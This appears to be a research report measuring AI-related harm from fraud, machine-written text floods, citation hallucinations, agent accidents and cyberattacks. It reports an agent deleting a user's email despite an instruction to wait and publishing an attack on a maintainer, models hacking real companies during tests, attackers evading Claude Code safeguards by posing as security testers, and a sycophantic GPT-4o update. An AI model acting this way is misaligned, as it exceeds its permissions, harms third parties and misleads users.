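| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | Requests for payment from a supposed superior |
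| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | Calls from a supposed relative in distress |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | False identities in online job interviews |

The clearest figure for cloned voices is for distress calls, in which a fraudster imitates a relative who urgently needs money. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these calls in 2025, about 0.6% of the AI-related total, though some of the callers may have used no software. The four types of crime in the table add up to $694 million, or 78% of the total, but much of that involved written messages or video. The two figures are too far apart to support any claim about how much money Americans lost to cloned voices.

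The complaint data have other problems. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime accounts for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints and $799 million of the $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", because many victims don't realize AI was used. That is likely, but any complaint that refers to AI qualifies, so the total could also include money lost to a fake "AI trading" scheme run by people who used no AI.

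Total fraud figures do cover earlier years. They show little change in the first two years after ElevenLabs' launch for two types of crime that may involve cloned voices.

| All complaints, with or without AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 17,823 | 17,910 | 23,159 |
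| Losses | $653 million | $672 million | $929 million |

Both rose in 2025, and better or more widely available voice cloning may have contributed. But reported losses from all internet crime also rose 26% that year, and most of the fraud in these two categories works without a cloned voice. The flat period before 2025 doesn't rule out an early increase in cloned-voice fraud either, because the categories are so large. Losses to distress calls could grow tenfold, from $5 million to $50 million, and add only about 5% to the total for confidence and romance fraud.

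## ChatGPT's launch and the flood of machine-written text

Much of the fraud in the FBI's figures needs only written messages. Software that could write them had been on sale since 2020, but it became free and easy to use on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Few events have widened access to AI so abruptly with so little change to the underlying model. Dawn's *Litbuzz* (2023) reports that ChatGPT had a million users within four days.

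### What changed on 30 November 2022

OpenAI had sold developers access to GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text a user supplies, since 2020. It added closely related GPT-3.5 models in early 2022. Customers paid by the amount of text and had to learn how to phrase a request. The models could already write passable prose. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) includes a fraudulent email, aimed at a particular kind of employee, that GPT-3 wrote in about two seconds for less than a cent.

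ChatGPT was free, ran in a web browser and required no skill beyond typing. Restrictions on use had, if anything, tightened, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some harmful requests.

ChatGPT's launch changed capability as well as access. OpenAI had fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on conversations, so ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions and revise its work when a user complained. Earlier GPT-3.5 models could already follow single instructions, so the new capability was a modest step. An expert could have got much the same spam email or short story from the older models, so for those uses the launch was close to a pure change in access. This is less true of long technical answers that the user refines over several exchanges.

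### The first floods

On 5 December, five days after the launch, the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow (2022) banned answers written with ChatGPT. It called the ban temporary, but kept it and later widened it to all generative AI. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* quotes the moderators' explanation that users had posted thousands of these answers, and that someone with expertise had to read many of them closely to see that they were wrong. The volunteers who check answers could not keep up.

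Most of the people posting these answers presumably meant no harm, so this was closer to an accident than to misuse. The site's users are also unusual in that many are programmers who could have used OpenAI's API before the launch. Lack of skill therefore can't explain why no comparable flood had forced a ban earlier. The likelier reasons are the price, the small effort of setting up the older models, and ChatGPT's better answers to technical questions. The moderators' account does not show how much each one mattered.

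*Clarkesworld*, an American magazine that pays for science fiction stories, has a better record because its editor, Neil Clarke, counted the people it banned each month for plagiarism or machine-written spam. Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* reproduces the graph of those bans. The December figure below is a reader's estimate from that graph, published in Marginal Revolution's *One path for science fiction submissions* (2023). The other figures come from Newser.

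| Period | Bans for plagiarism or machine-written stories |
|---|---|
| Typical month before ChatGPT | About 10 |
| December 2022 | About 50 |
| January 2023 | About 120 |
| 1–20 February 2023 | Over 500 |

The magazine banned about four people a day in January and 25 a day in February. OpenAI released no major new model in that time, so better AI cannot explain the sixfold increase. More people had heard of the tool, and some had heard that it could earn money. Clarke (2023) reports in *A Concerning Trend* that the worst-hit magazines paid well, were always open to submissions, and were recommended by websites promoting "write for money" schemes. On 20 February, after more than 50 spam submissions arrived before noon, Clarke closed the magazine to new stories.

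Part of the early increase in bans may have nothing to do with AI, because plagiarism had already risen towards the end of 2022, before chatbots attracted attention. Clarke also decided which stories were machine-written and kept the method secret so that spammers could not adapt to it. The count has no known error rate as a result, but misjudgements alone could hardly explain a rise from ten bans a month to 500.

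None of these stories had much chance of succeeding. Clarke told Fortune (2023) that ChatGPT let people make "quick, free, and easy content" that they had no hope of selling to the magazine. The attempts themselves did the damage, because an editor had to deal with every one. In the harm formula, a success rate, s, near zero should bring the whole product near zero. But harm of this kind grows with the number of people who try, N × a, however bad the results are, which makes it unusually sensitive to access.

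The problem persisted after the magazine reopened. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counted 14,805 submissions in 2025, excluding those that led to bans for AI use. The monthly average was about 130 higher than in 2024. The monthly average of stories that the staff suspected of AI assistance, but could not be sure about, rose by about the same amount, so they account for essentially all of the growth.

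Student use probably began just as quickly, but it is much harder to date. Students hand in their work privately, and a teacher who suspects AI often has only a detector's result. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023) tested several detectors on programming students' assignments and on ChatGPT's answers. CopyLeaks, the best overall, was 97.06% accurate. Only GPTKit had no false alarms on the full set of students' own work, but it sometimes flagged the same work after the researchers removed the last paragraph.

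Errors of that size can make cheating appear to surge. If a detector flags 3% of honest essays, a school that starts checking 1,000 essays a term will flag about 30 even if nobody has used AI. The school could correct for this by running the detector on essays written before November 2022.

### Spam, targeted fraud and false claims

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago used that kind of correction on email. With Barracuda, an email security company, they studied hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious messages sent between February 2022 and April 2025. They assumed people had written every message sent before ChatGPT's launch, so if a detector flagged one of those, they counted it as a false alarm, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025).

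The share of messages that a detector flags depends on three numbers: the true share of machine-written messages (m), the share of those that it catches (t), and the share of human-written messages that it flags by mistake (f):

flagged share = m × t + (1 − m) × f

For messages sent before the launch, m is assumed to be zero, so the share that the detector flags is f. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector flags 2% of messages before the launch and 50% at some later date. If it catches every machine-written message, t is 1 and the machine-written share at the later date is (0.50 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.02), or 49%. If it misses some, the share is higher.

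All three detectors the researchers used showed the machine-written share rising steadily after the launch. By April 2025, the most precise one put it at at least 51% of spam and about 14% of business email compromise, the fake payment requests in the FBI's figures.

The researchers assumed that people wrote all the spam sent before ChatGPT's launch, so they counted any of it flagged as AI-written as a false alarm. But GPT-3 was already on sale in 2022, and if spammers were using it, the method would have missed small amounts of AI-written spam from before the launch. The flagged share started to climb after the launch, and that finding does not depend on the assumption. The sample also contains only messages that Barracuda's own systems caught, so it leaves out any that were good enough to get through.

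The gap between 51% and 14% matters because spammers and payment fraudsters had access to the same chatbots. Spammers need large numbers of messages, which chatbots can write cheaply. To request a wire transfer, a fraudster needs to know who approves payments and when, and free text generation does little to help them find out.

A large machine-written share also doesn't necessarily mean more harm. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that Wei Hao, the study's lead author, said attackers mainly used AI to remove typos and grammatical errors and had not changed their strategies. Complaints to the FBI about business email compromise stayed flat between 2023 and 2024, while the machine-written share rose. Over those two years at least, fraudsters seem to have changed how they wrote without a visible rise in the number of victims.

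False claims online follow a similar pattern. *Beyond speculation* (2025) ran detectors over multilingual texts that professional fact-checkers had examined. The machine-written share rose most in 2023. The detectors also flagged a few texts from 2019 and earlier, which serve as a baseline because they were either false alarms or the work of older software such as translation programs.

In the worst case on labelled test texts, 93% of those the combined detectors flagged were machine-written. That figure would be much lower where machine-written text is rare. If half of the test texts were machine-written but only 2% of real ones are, only one in five flagged real texts would be machine-written. The rise since 2019 is therefore more reliable than the level in any one year, provided the false-alarm rate stayed about the same.

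### GPT-4 as the opposite test

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, at first mainly to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers on a waiting list. It was clearly more capable than GPT-3.5, but far fewer people could use it. If capability drove the floods of machine-written text, they should have grown faster that spring.

GPT-4's release does not fully separate the effects of new capabilities from those of wider access. Microsoft's free Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4. Two weeks before the release, OpenAI had also cut the price of GPT-3.5 for developers to about a tenth of its previous level, so access was widening at the same time.

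No series shows a clear change in trend when GPT-4 was released in March 2023. Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* describes a continual increase in machine-written spam from November 2022 to early 2024, with no jump that March, though a steady climb could hide a modest acceleration. *Clarkesworld*'s bans rose fastest before GPT-4's release, and the magazine interrupted the count by closing submissions three weeks before it. The fact-checking data are yearly, so ChatGPT's launch and GPT-4's release both affect the 2023 figure. Only faults at Microsoft's cloud service rose sharply when GPT-4 came out, and these were mostly outages and errors.

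The floods were already under way with the older model, so they did not require GPT-4. These data are too coarse to show whether GPT-4 later made them larger.

Experiments show that better models write more effective phishing emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested phishing emails on 101 people. Fully automated AI emails and emails by human experts each got 54% of recipients to click a link, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. In an earlier experiment with 112 people, emails that GPT wrote alone got 30–44% of recipients to click, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method.

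*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes a system that searched the web for information about each of 7,700 participants and wrote them personalized messages. These messages drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, which did equally well whether a person or a model wrote them. The attacker's advantage therefore came from automated research on the target rather than from fluent prose. ChatGPT could not search the web when it launched, so this part of the threat came with a later capability. Both experiments measured only clicks, which a criminal would still have to turn into money.

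### What criminals made of it

Companies that sell protection have a reason to describe AI crime as large and growing. BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated* reports a figure from the email-security company VIPRE that is almost three times the 14% that Hao's team found. Barracuda has the same commercial interest, but its figure comes from work with university researchers, who checked their detectors against older mail. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which security professionals quickly debunked a report from MIT's business school that said 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled.

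Dupont and colleagues studied what criminals told each other about AI on forums monitored by Flare, a company that collects intelligence on cybercrime. Their search returned 12,707 discussions of AI between January and July 2025. They kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. They left out discussions of sexual images, supposed AI investment schemes, and bare lists of free tools. They then manually sorted the conversations by theme.

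The most common theme was how to use ordinary commercial products for crime. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 conversations about legal tools, more than any other tool. Many contributors liked open models because they had fewer restrictions and ran privately, but others complained that those models were much weaker than the commercial ones. About 18% of the material expressed concerns. Contributors said that AI wrote faulty code, that AI companies could be watching them, and that machine-written posts were lowering the quality of their forums.

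Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. A small core of innovators was debating what AI was good for, and they saw more promise in fraud than in writing malicious software. One leading forum did not open a section on AI until March 2025.

The study has limits that could bias it in either direction. Undercover analysts write some of the posts on such forums, and criminals with a profitable method have good reason not to describe it. Flare supplied the data, and one of the three researchers works there. The study period also ended before the AI-run intrusions that began in late 2025, so the doubts about hacking may be out of date. Even so, the posts are hard to reconcile with an immediate transformation of crime, because experienced offenders were still unsure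 whether the tool was worth using when hundreds of millions of people had it.

The market for criminal chatbots supports their caution. Contributors mentioned 27 such products in 50 conversations, but only six came up more than twice, and some forum members dismissed the products as marketing stunts. The best known is WormGPT, which appeared in mid-2023. Its seller reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. If so, the model had been freely available for two years before anyone turned it into such a product, and that happened within months of ChatGPT making the idea familiar. Knowing how the model could be used seems to have mattered more than having access to it. One contributor said instead that WormGPT merely passed requests to ChatGPT with instructions to ignore its rules. If that is right, the product was still a consequence of ChatGPT's launch.

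### arXiv's cap and the record month after it

The largest recent flood is in science. Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free archive, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check each one. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the number of papers submitted to arXiv in three Septembers.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
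| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions first doubled over eight years, growing by an average of about 10% a year, then doubled again in two years, at about 40% a year. ChatGPT launched during the slower period. In September 2024, after nearly two years of free chatbots, submissions were still close to their long-term trend. The surge came later, with models that could analyse data, write code and design parts of an experiment as well as produce text.

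That timing supports the capability explanation. A weaker system can write a bad short story from one request, but producing something that resembles a research paper takes a more capable one. Access was also growing after 2024, and Boboris blames tools that were becoming both "more advanced and accessible". Three data points are too few to show how much capability and access each contributed.

Some of the extra papers are good, since arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the work meets its standards. The field of AI has also attracted more researchers. 闻乐 (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while other categories roughly doubled. The boom in AI research therefore can't explain all of the growth. The clearest sign of harm is the burden on moderators. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said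 that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026).

arXiv had already tried narrower measures. In late 2025 it stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to find an established one to vouch for them. Then it threatened a year's suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI text. CERN Courier (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that would trigger one, including references to papers that do not exist, the same failure that has put invented cases into court filings.

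On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Rejected papers count towards the limit. In the harm formula, the cap limits how often each person can try, without making AI less capable or harder to get.

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. The record does not prove that the cap failed, because the total might have been higher without it.

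The astronomy blog telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can get around it by taking turns. At two papers each, October's total required at least 21,076 submitters. A cap on each account can restrain the few prolific authors Dietterich described, but it cannot hold down a total that so many people contribute to.

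## Accidents as more people rely on AI for more

Most people who submit arXiv papers with invented references probably don't mean to deceive anyone. They use a tool that usually works and don't check the result. Few people with a voice cloner will try to steal with it, but anyone who asks a chatbot for references can get a false one. A safeguard that blocks harmful requests can't prevent this, because asking for references is harmless.

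Accidents depend on how many people use a system, how far they trust it and what it has permission to do. A formula for them needs different factors from the one for misuse:

harm = uses × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches × damage per uncaught error

Wider access means more uses, and the model determines how often those uses produce errors. When people trust a system, they check it less, so more of its errors go uncaught. The damage an error does depends largely on the system's permissions. A chatbot that can only produce text has to mislead someone before it does harm, while a program that controls a mailbox can delete the contents directly.

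Greater capability should lower the error rate, but it also encourages people to check less and grant more permissions. Suppose one model invents 25% of its citations and a wary user catches 99% of the fakes, so 0.25% of all citations are fakes that slip through. A better model invents only 1.2%, but its user has stopped worrying and catches half of them, so 0.6% slip through. The better model invents about one-twentieth as many citations, yet more than twice as many fakes end up in finished work. The checking rates are hypothetical, but court records give some idea of how the real rates have changed.

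### Invented court cases

In June 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a filing in *Mata v. Avianca*. ChatGPT had made up at least six of the decisions they cited. When the court asked about the cases, the lawyers first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected such cases since April 2025. He says his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. A case therefore appears only if someone files the material, someone notices it and a judge writes about it. Many entries record only a warning.

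The count rose steeply until the end of 2025. Among American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, more than lawyers did. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

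The worldwide count has since fallen every quarter, according to figures Charlotin gave Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

| Period in 2026 | Cases worldwide | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 154 |
| April to June | 435 | 145 |
| July to September | 376 | 125 |
| 1 October to 23 November | 117 | About 65 |

Delays in finding cases could explain some of the fall. The database held 2,334 cases in November, 1,390 from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. But Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) put the total at 719 around the turn of the year, so nearly a quarter of the older cases had not yet been found.

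Older cases are still being added to the database. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to Vaquill, and 2,334 by 23 November. At most 117 of the 150 new entries were decided since the start of October, so at least 33 are older. The third quarter has only 86 fewer cases than the first, and further additions could erase part of that decline. The much sharper drop since October is even less certain.

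The decline may not extend to every country. The barrister Matthew Lee listed 76 confirmed or suspected British cases on 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 less than eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He published the totals on those dates, but the added cases could include older decisions.

Documented cases are rare compared with the amount of litigation. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, puts the rate at about one for every 41,000 American cases filed since January 2023. Charlotin also thinks there are not that many, "all things considered". Neither assessment includes fakes that no court noticed.

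### Did accidents rise while models improved?

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT, each the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up the models' over 8,000 citations in two legal databases. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases.

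| Year | US decisions involving lawyers | Invented citations, free ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | About 25% (GPT-3.5) |
| 2024 | 14 | 1.23% (best GPT-4o version) |
| 2025 | 207 | 6.57% (GPT-5.1, late in the year) |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 | Not tested |

Between 2023 and 2024 the error rate fell about twentyfold while the number of cases rose from four to 14, though these counts are tiny. In 2025 the error rate and the number of cases both rose. GPT-5.1, the free model at the end of that year, invented citations about five times as often as the best model of 2024, so worse models may have contributed to the rise in cases. They can't easily account for all of it, because cases rose almost fifteenfold and GPT-5.1 arrived only near the end of the year.

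A small error rate also matters more in a long document. Eight models and 92 requests make 736 documents, or about 11 citations each if every model answered every request once. If each citation has an independent chance e of being fake, the chance that a document with 11 citations contains at least one fake is

1 − (1 − e)^11

That gives 96% for GPT-3.5, 13% for the best GPT-4o version and 53% for GPT-5.1. Real errors probably cluster in particular documents, which would lower all three figures. But newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

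AI use grew a great deal over the same period. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that researchers found signs of AI drafting in almost none of the complaints they examined from 2022, but in more than a third of those from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. They calibrated their method on filings known to contain AI errors and on filings from before ChatGPT. Calibration matters because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

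Trust is much harder to measure. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that polished answers encourage people to assume the answers are correct, even as accuracy improves. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems. The share showing overreliance on AI without a lawyer rose from zero in 2023 to 9.5% in 2025 and January 2026. But only 17 of the posts were from 2023, and a sample that small would contain no such posts about 18% of the time even if the true share had been 9.5% all along.

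Lawyers can also trust specialist tools too much. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research products, some marketed as free of hallucinations, gave false or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. That rate includes errors other than invented cases, so it isn't comparable with Liu and colleagues' percentages. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the American entries involving lawyers, and a product sold to the profession in roughly 30 to 40 of those.

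The most likely explanation for the rise in accidents is that use grew faster than accuracy improved, and that accuracy in free models stopped improving for a while in 2025. It is unknown how much people's trust in AI contributed to the rise.

### Better detection and the fall in 2026

Judges and lawyers have also become more alert to fake citations. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that this explains much of the growth in cases. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in December, but according to the article, better detection would probably also have uncovered a batch of cases from 2023 and 2024, and it had not.

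The argument counts against the possibility that Charlotin simply became better at searching, because he should then have found more old decisions. It doesn't rule out judges becoming more vigilant, which would raise only the newer counts. If a judge overlooked a fake citation in 2023, there was no decision about it for Charlotin to find.

People probably did become more vigilant. An ABA Journal article from June 2026, quoted by the blogger Currier, describes courts admonishing lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in their opponents' filings. Currier also quotes a press report that some lawyers look for the worst examples and post them online. So part of the rise in recorded cases is probably due to people catching a larger share of fake citations.

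Fake references in scientific papers can be counted without relying on a judge to notice them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in nonexistent ones after AI writing tools became common, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. The rise was strongest in fields that took up AI quickly, and journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of the fakes. Researchers and litigants may behave differently, but the audit makes it unlikely that court cases grew mostly because people were looking harder.

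Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall in cases in 2026. That is plausible, since use was still growing and the pressure on lawyers to spot fakes had, if anything, increased. If so, more capable models reduced accidents despite wider access, which seldom happens with misuse. But Liu and colleagues' tests stop at GPT-5.1, so there is no comparable error rate for the months in which cases fell.

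Automatic checking could have the same effect even if drafting doesn't improve. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that a GPT-5 system with access to legal databases caught every nonexistent citation in a test but missed about 16% of the citations that misrepresented a real case. If more people run such checks before filing, invented cases will become rarer but subtler errors will remain, and judges may not recognise those as AI mistakes. Judges may also have tired of discussing the subject. The database requires more than a passing reference to AI, so a ruling that deals with a fake citation in one line may not be counted.

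### The GPT-4o update

In the court records, the number of users and the quality of the models changed together. But in April 2025, OpenAI changed the behaviour of a model that hundreds of millions of people already used, while its price and availability stayed the same.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and, in one case, a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

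OpenAI explained on 2 May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers, and the new signal weakened others that had kept flattery in check. The standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead.

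The model's existing users got a worse product overnight. In the accident formula, the error rate rose for everyone at once. The model gained no important new abilities and no new group of people gained access, so this was neither a capability jump nor an access jump. The number of users still mattered, because a change that makes a bad answer slightly more likely can affect many people when hundreds of millions are asking.

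It is much less clear whether the update injured anyone. There is no weekly count of mental health crises among ChatGPT users, so those few days can't be compared with the weeks around them. Some of the most serious allegations concern GPT-4o before the update. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 later sued OpenAI, alleging that months of conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. The update was released two weeks after he died, so if the allegations are right, restoring the earlier version could not have removed the whole problem.

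Reports of harm continued after the withdrawal. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) collects coverage from that December, including warnings from doctors who linked long chatbot conversations to some cases of psychosis. Such reports cannot show whether a chatbot made someone worse or whether the person was already becoming ill and talked to one a lot.

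The number of people at risk is large in any case. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Most of them presumably had these thoughts for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so the figure measures how many vulnerable people use it rather than how many it harms.

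Models have since become better at responding to users in severe crisis, but significant gaps remain, according to a study of more than 50,000 simulated conversations described in International Business Times' *Chatbots Are Getting Better at Spotting Suicide Risk* (2026). Simulations can reveal a change like the April update before release if someone thinks to test for it, but they can't measure how many real users come to harm.

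### OpenClaw and the effect of permissions

An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, look at the results and choose the next step. OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, became very popular in late January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. Depending on what the user allows, it can read and send email, change files and run commands. It relied on language models that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already sold, so the main change was that more people gave those models control of their accounts and computers.

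The accidents that followed could not have happened with a chatbot that only produces text. In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. By her account, the inbox was so large that the program had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction to wait. She had come to trust the routine because it had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox.

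The same month, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains widely used charting software, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then researched him and published a blog post attacking his character. Whether that counts as an accident depends on what the agent's owner had told it to do. A reporter who covers AI was later fired for publishing AI-invented quotes in a story about the episode. Axios lists this among its cases of experts trusting false output.

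Much of the other trouble was misuse. Koi Security, a security company, found that 341 of 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public directory were malicious. Criminals had uploaded them, but they were dangerous because of the permissions users had already given the agent. With those permissions, an add-on that would be harmless inside a chatbot could steal passwords from a computer.

These accidents are individual stories, often from people whose posts attract attention, so they don't show how widespread the harm is. The number of active users is also too uncertain to calculate a rate. More than 100,000 people had marked OpenClaw as a favourite on GitHub by early February, but many of them may never have run it. OpenClaw does show that people can give a program more permissions without a better model, and that a program's safe record with few permissions is weak evidence of how it will behave with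 more.

### Accidents during testing

Some accidents happen without any public users. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

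Anthropic's September assessment blamed the faulty set-up only in part. The company also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what it had intended, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done in these four cases, which did not include a separate incident reported by British government testers.

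Meta and Google had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. OpenAI disclosed nine misalignment incidents of its own in September, according to Last Week in AI (2026).

Capability mattered far more here than it did for fake citations. A model with little hacking skill could have had the same accidental internet connection and done nothing serious with it. Developers also give better models harder tests, with more tools and more time. The number of users hardly mattered, because a single test run could damage a company that had never agreed to take part.

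These cases come from what the companies and outside testers chose to disclose, so they don't show how often such accidents happen or whether they are becoming more common. But they do show that a safety check at public release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm. The check would have to come before the test, when staff can still confirm that the model has no route to real systems.

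## Cyberattacks before and after strong models became open

The models that broke into outside companies during tests did so by accident, but attackers want the ability to do it deliberately. In 2026, an advanced form of this ability was at first available only through one company's restricted programme, and less than five months later it was in a model that anyone could download. So it is unusually clear when capability jumped and when access did. The harm is harder to measure because officials have described a rise in attacks but haven't published counts.

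### A state-linked campaign and a restricted model

Attackers were using AI agents before the strongest models became open. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got past the safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. The agent mostly ran ordinary security tools that anyone can get, and it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

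Any paying customer could use Claude Code, so keeping the model's weights private did not stop determined attackers from using it. But Anthropic could see what the group was doing, ban its accounts and warn the targets, which it could not have done with a downloaded model.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave about 50 partners access under Project Glasswing, a programme in which software makers and other defenders use it to search their own code for flaws.

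By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 per partner. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and many maintain software that lots of other organisations rely on. Anthropic said the delays now came from checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than from finding them.

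The April jump was less sharp than the word "first" implies. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such a model, and that a security company, Aisle, said its own agents had beaten Mythos in several tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also brought a large jump in April. April 2026 is still a reasonable date for the jump in building complex exploits without expert help, but the 2025 campaign shows that the capability for simpler break-ins arrived earlier.

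### When comparable models reached the public

Five releases between April and August gave different groups of people access to strong hacking models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners, with about 150 more joining from June |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards against hacking; unavailable from 12 June to 1 July |
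| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | Anyone, with open weights |
| Late August | GLM-5.3 | Anyone, with open weights |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 also has classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who narrowly evaded them would still be far from anything dangerous.

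Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It later found that several weaker models, including one with open weights, could identify the same flaws. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The 19-day suspension could have shown how removing access affects harm, but nobody has published the weekly attack figures needed to measure this.

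By 23 June, OpenAI's specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber was outperforming Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both made organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. By July, the public could use a Mythos-class model for most purposes, but the developers were still trying to restrict its hacking skills to approved users.

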